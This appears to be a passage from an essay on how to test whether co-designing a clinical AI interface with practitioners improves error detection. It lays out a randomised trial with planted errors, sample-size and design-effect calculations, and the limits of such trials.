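Roshanov and colleagues recommend randomised trials that compare the same system with and without a particular feature. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* collects such direct comparisons and finds that decision support probably works better when combined with other measures. This is another reason not to credit a co-designed tool with the effects of the training or coaching that came with it.

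Co-design is harder to remove for such a trial than an override prompt, because practitioners may have influenced everything from the threshold to the wording. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to compare two complete interfaces for the same AI, one that practitioners and designers created together and one that experts designed.

The trial could work as follows:

1. Both teams receive the same model, budget and deadline. If nurses spend 48 paid hours in workshops, the expert team can spend the same amount on something else, such as more prototypes.
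2. Researchers plant errors in some of a set of old patient records.
3. Clinicians who took part in neither design receive the same training and are randomly assigned to one interface. Nobody tells them how it was made.
4. The researchers count how many wrong outputs the clinicians reject and how many correct ones they accept. They also record the time taken and ask about satisfaction, and they report each result separately.

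The result would depend heavily on what the expert team is allowed to do. If its members never speak to a nurse, the trial measures the value of having any contact with users at all, and co-design will probably do much better. If they interview nurses and test drafts with them, as in user-centred design, the trial measures what nurses add by sharing the decisions. Competent designers already study their users, so a hospital would learn more from the second comparison.

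### How many clinicians, and how many designs

Suppose clinicians catch 60% of the errors with the expert design, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If every judgement were independent, the number of error cases needed in each group would be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.1 is the difference to detect.

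But judgements by the same clinician are not independent, since a careful nurse will consistently catch more errors than a careless one. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike one clinician's judgements are than those of different clinicians, with 0 meaning no more alike. If it is 0.05 and each clinician sees 20 errors, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, called the design effect. Each group then needs about 690 error cases, or 35 clinicians.

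The errors also have to be fairly rare, or clinicians will start to expect them. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that one case in ten contains an error.

| Errors per clinician | Design effect | Clinicians per group | Total cases per clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 85 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 52 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 35 | 200 |
| 40 | 2.95 | 27 | 400 |

At a minute per case, 200 cases take more than three hours, so a team might prefer 52 clinicians with 100 cases each. The correlation of 0.05 is also a guess. If it were 0.15, the trial would need 68 clinicians per group with 20 errors each.

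Researchers could use far fewer clinicians if each one used both interfaces, on different cases and in random order, because differences between careful and careless clinicians would then largely cancel out. About 17 clinicians in total would be enough if each faced 20 errors per interface and the better design helped all of them equally. However, habits learned on one interface may affect how clinicians use the other.

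Most studies in this field are too small or include too few errors for such a comparison. PE Dx had 32 physicians, but its advice was wrong in only one of their 160 decisions. Twenty physicians reviewed g-AMIE's 60 cases, and its first diagnosis was wrong in 11. The sleep study had eight participants. The mammography experiment included more errors, with 27 radiologists each seeing 12 wrong suggestions, a total of 324. The experiment with a biased AI had 457 clinicians, so much larger samples are possible.

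A more difficult problem is that a trial with only one interface of each kind can't separate the effect of co-design from other differences between the design teams. The co-design team may have had a more talented designer, for example. Recruiting more clinicians to the trial would make the comparison of these two interfaces more precise, but it would not show how well another co-design team would do.

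To find that out, researchers would need several teams for each method. Suppose the share of errors caught by designs from the same method typically differs from their average by five percentage points. Detecting a ten-point advantage for co-design would then take at least four teams per method, even with unlimited clinicians, and realistically a few more. Building eight or more working interfaces for one AI would cost far more than recruiting 70 clinicians, though it would cost less if the teams designed on paper and a single group of programmers built the software.

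### Benefits that such a trial would miss

A trial that compares interfaces to the same AI begins after someone has decided that the hospital needs that AI. Kwan and colleagues suspect that hospitals often choose decision support because it is easy to install. Their example is a pop-up that reminds physicians when a powerful antibiotic is appropriate. A physician treating a very sick patient is worried about losing that patient, not about the wider harm from antibiotic overuse, and will probably ignore the pop-up. A programme in which specialists review antibiotic use might achieve much more.

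Physicians could point this out in the first meeting of a co-design project, and the hospital might then drop the pop-up. Such advice may be practitioners' most valuable contribution, but it leaves no interface to test. To measure its value, researchers would have to randomise whole projects. They might recruit 20 hospitals that respond too slowly to deteriorating patients, and have half work out a solution with their staff and half commission one from experts. Some of the solutions might involve no AI. Two years later, the researchers would compare how quickly patients receive treatment in the two groups.

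Few funders would pay for that. A single co-design team can test practitioners' individual requests for much less money, but those tests would not show whether the team's designers would have thought of the same ideas themselves.
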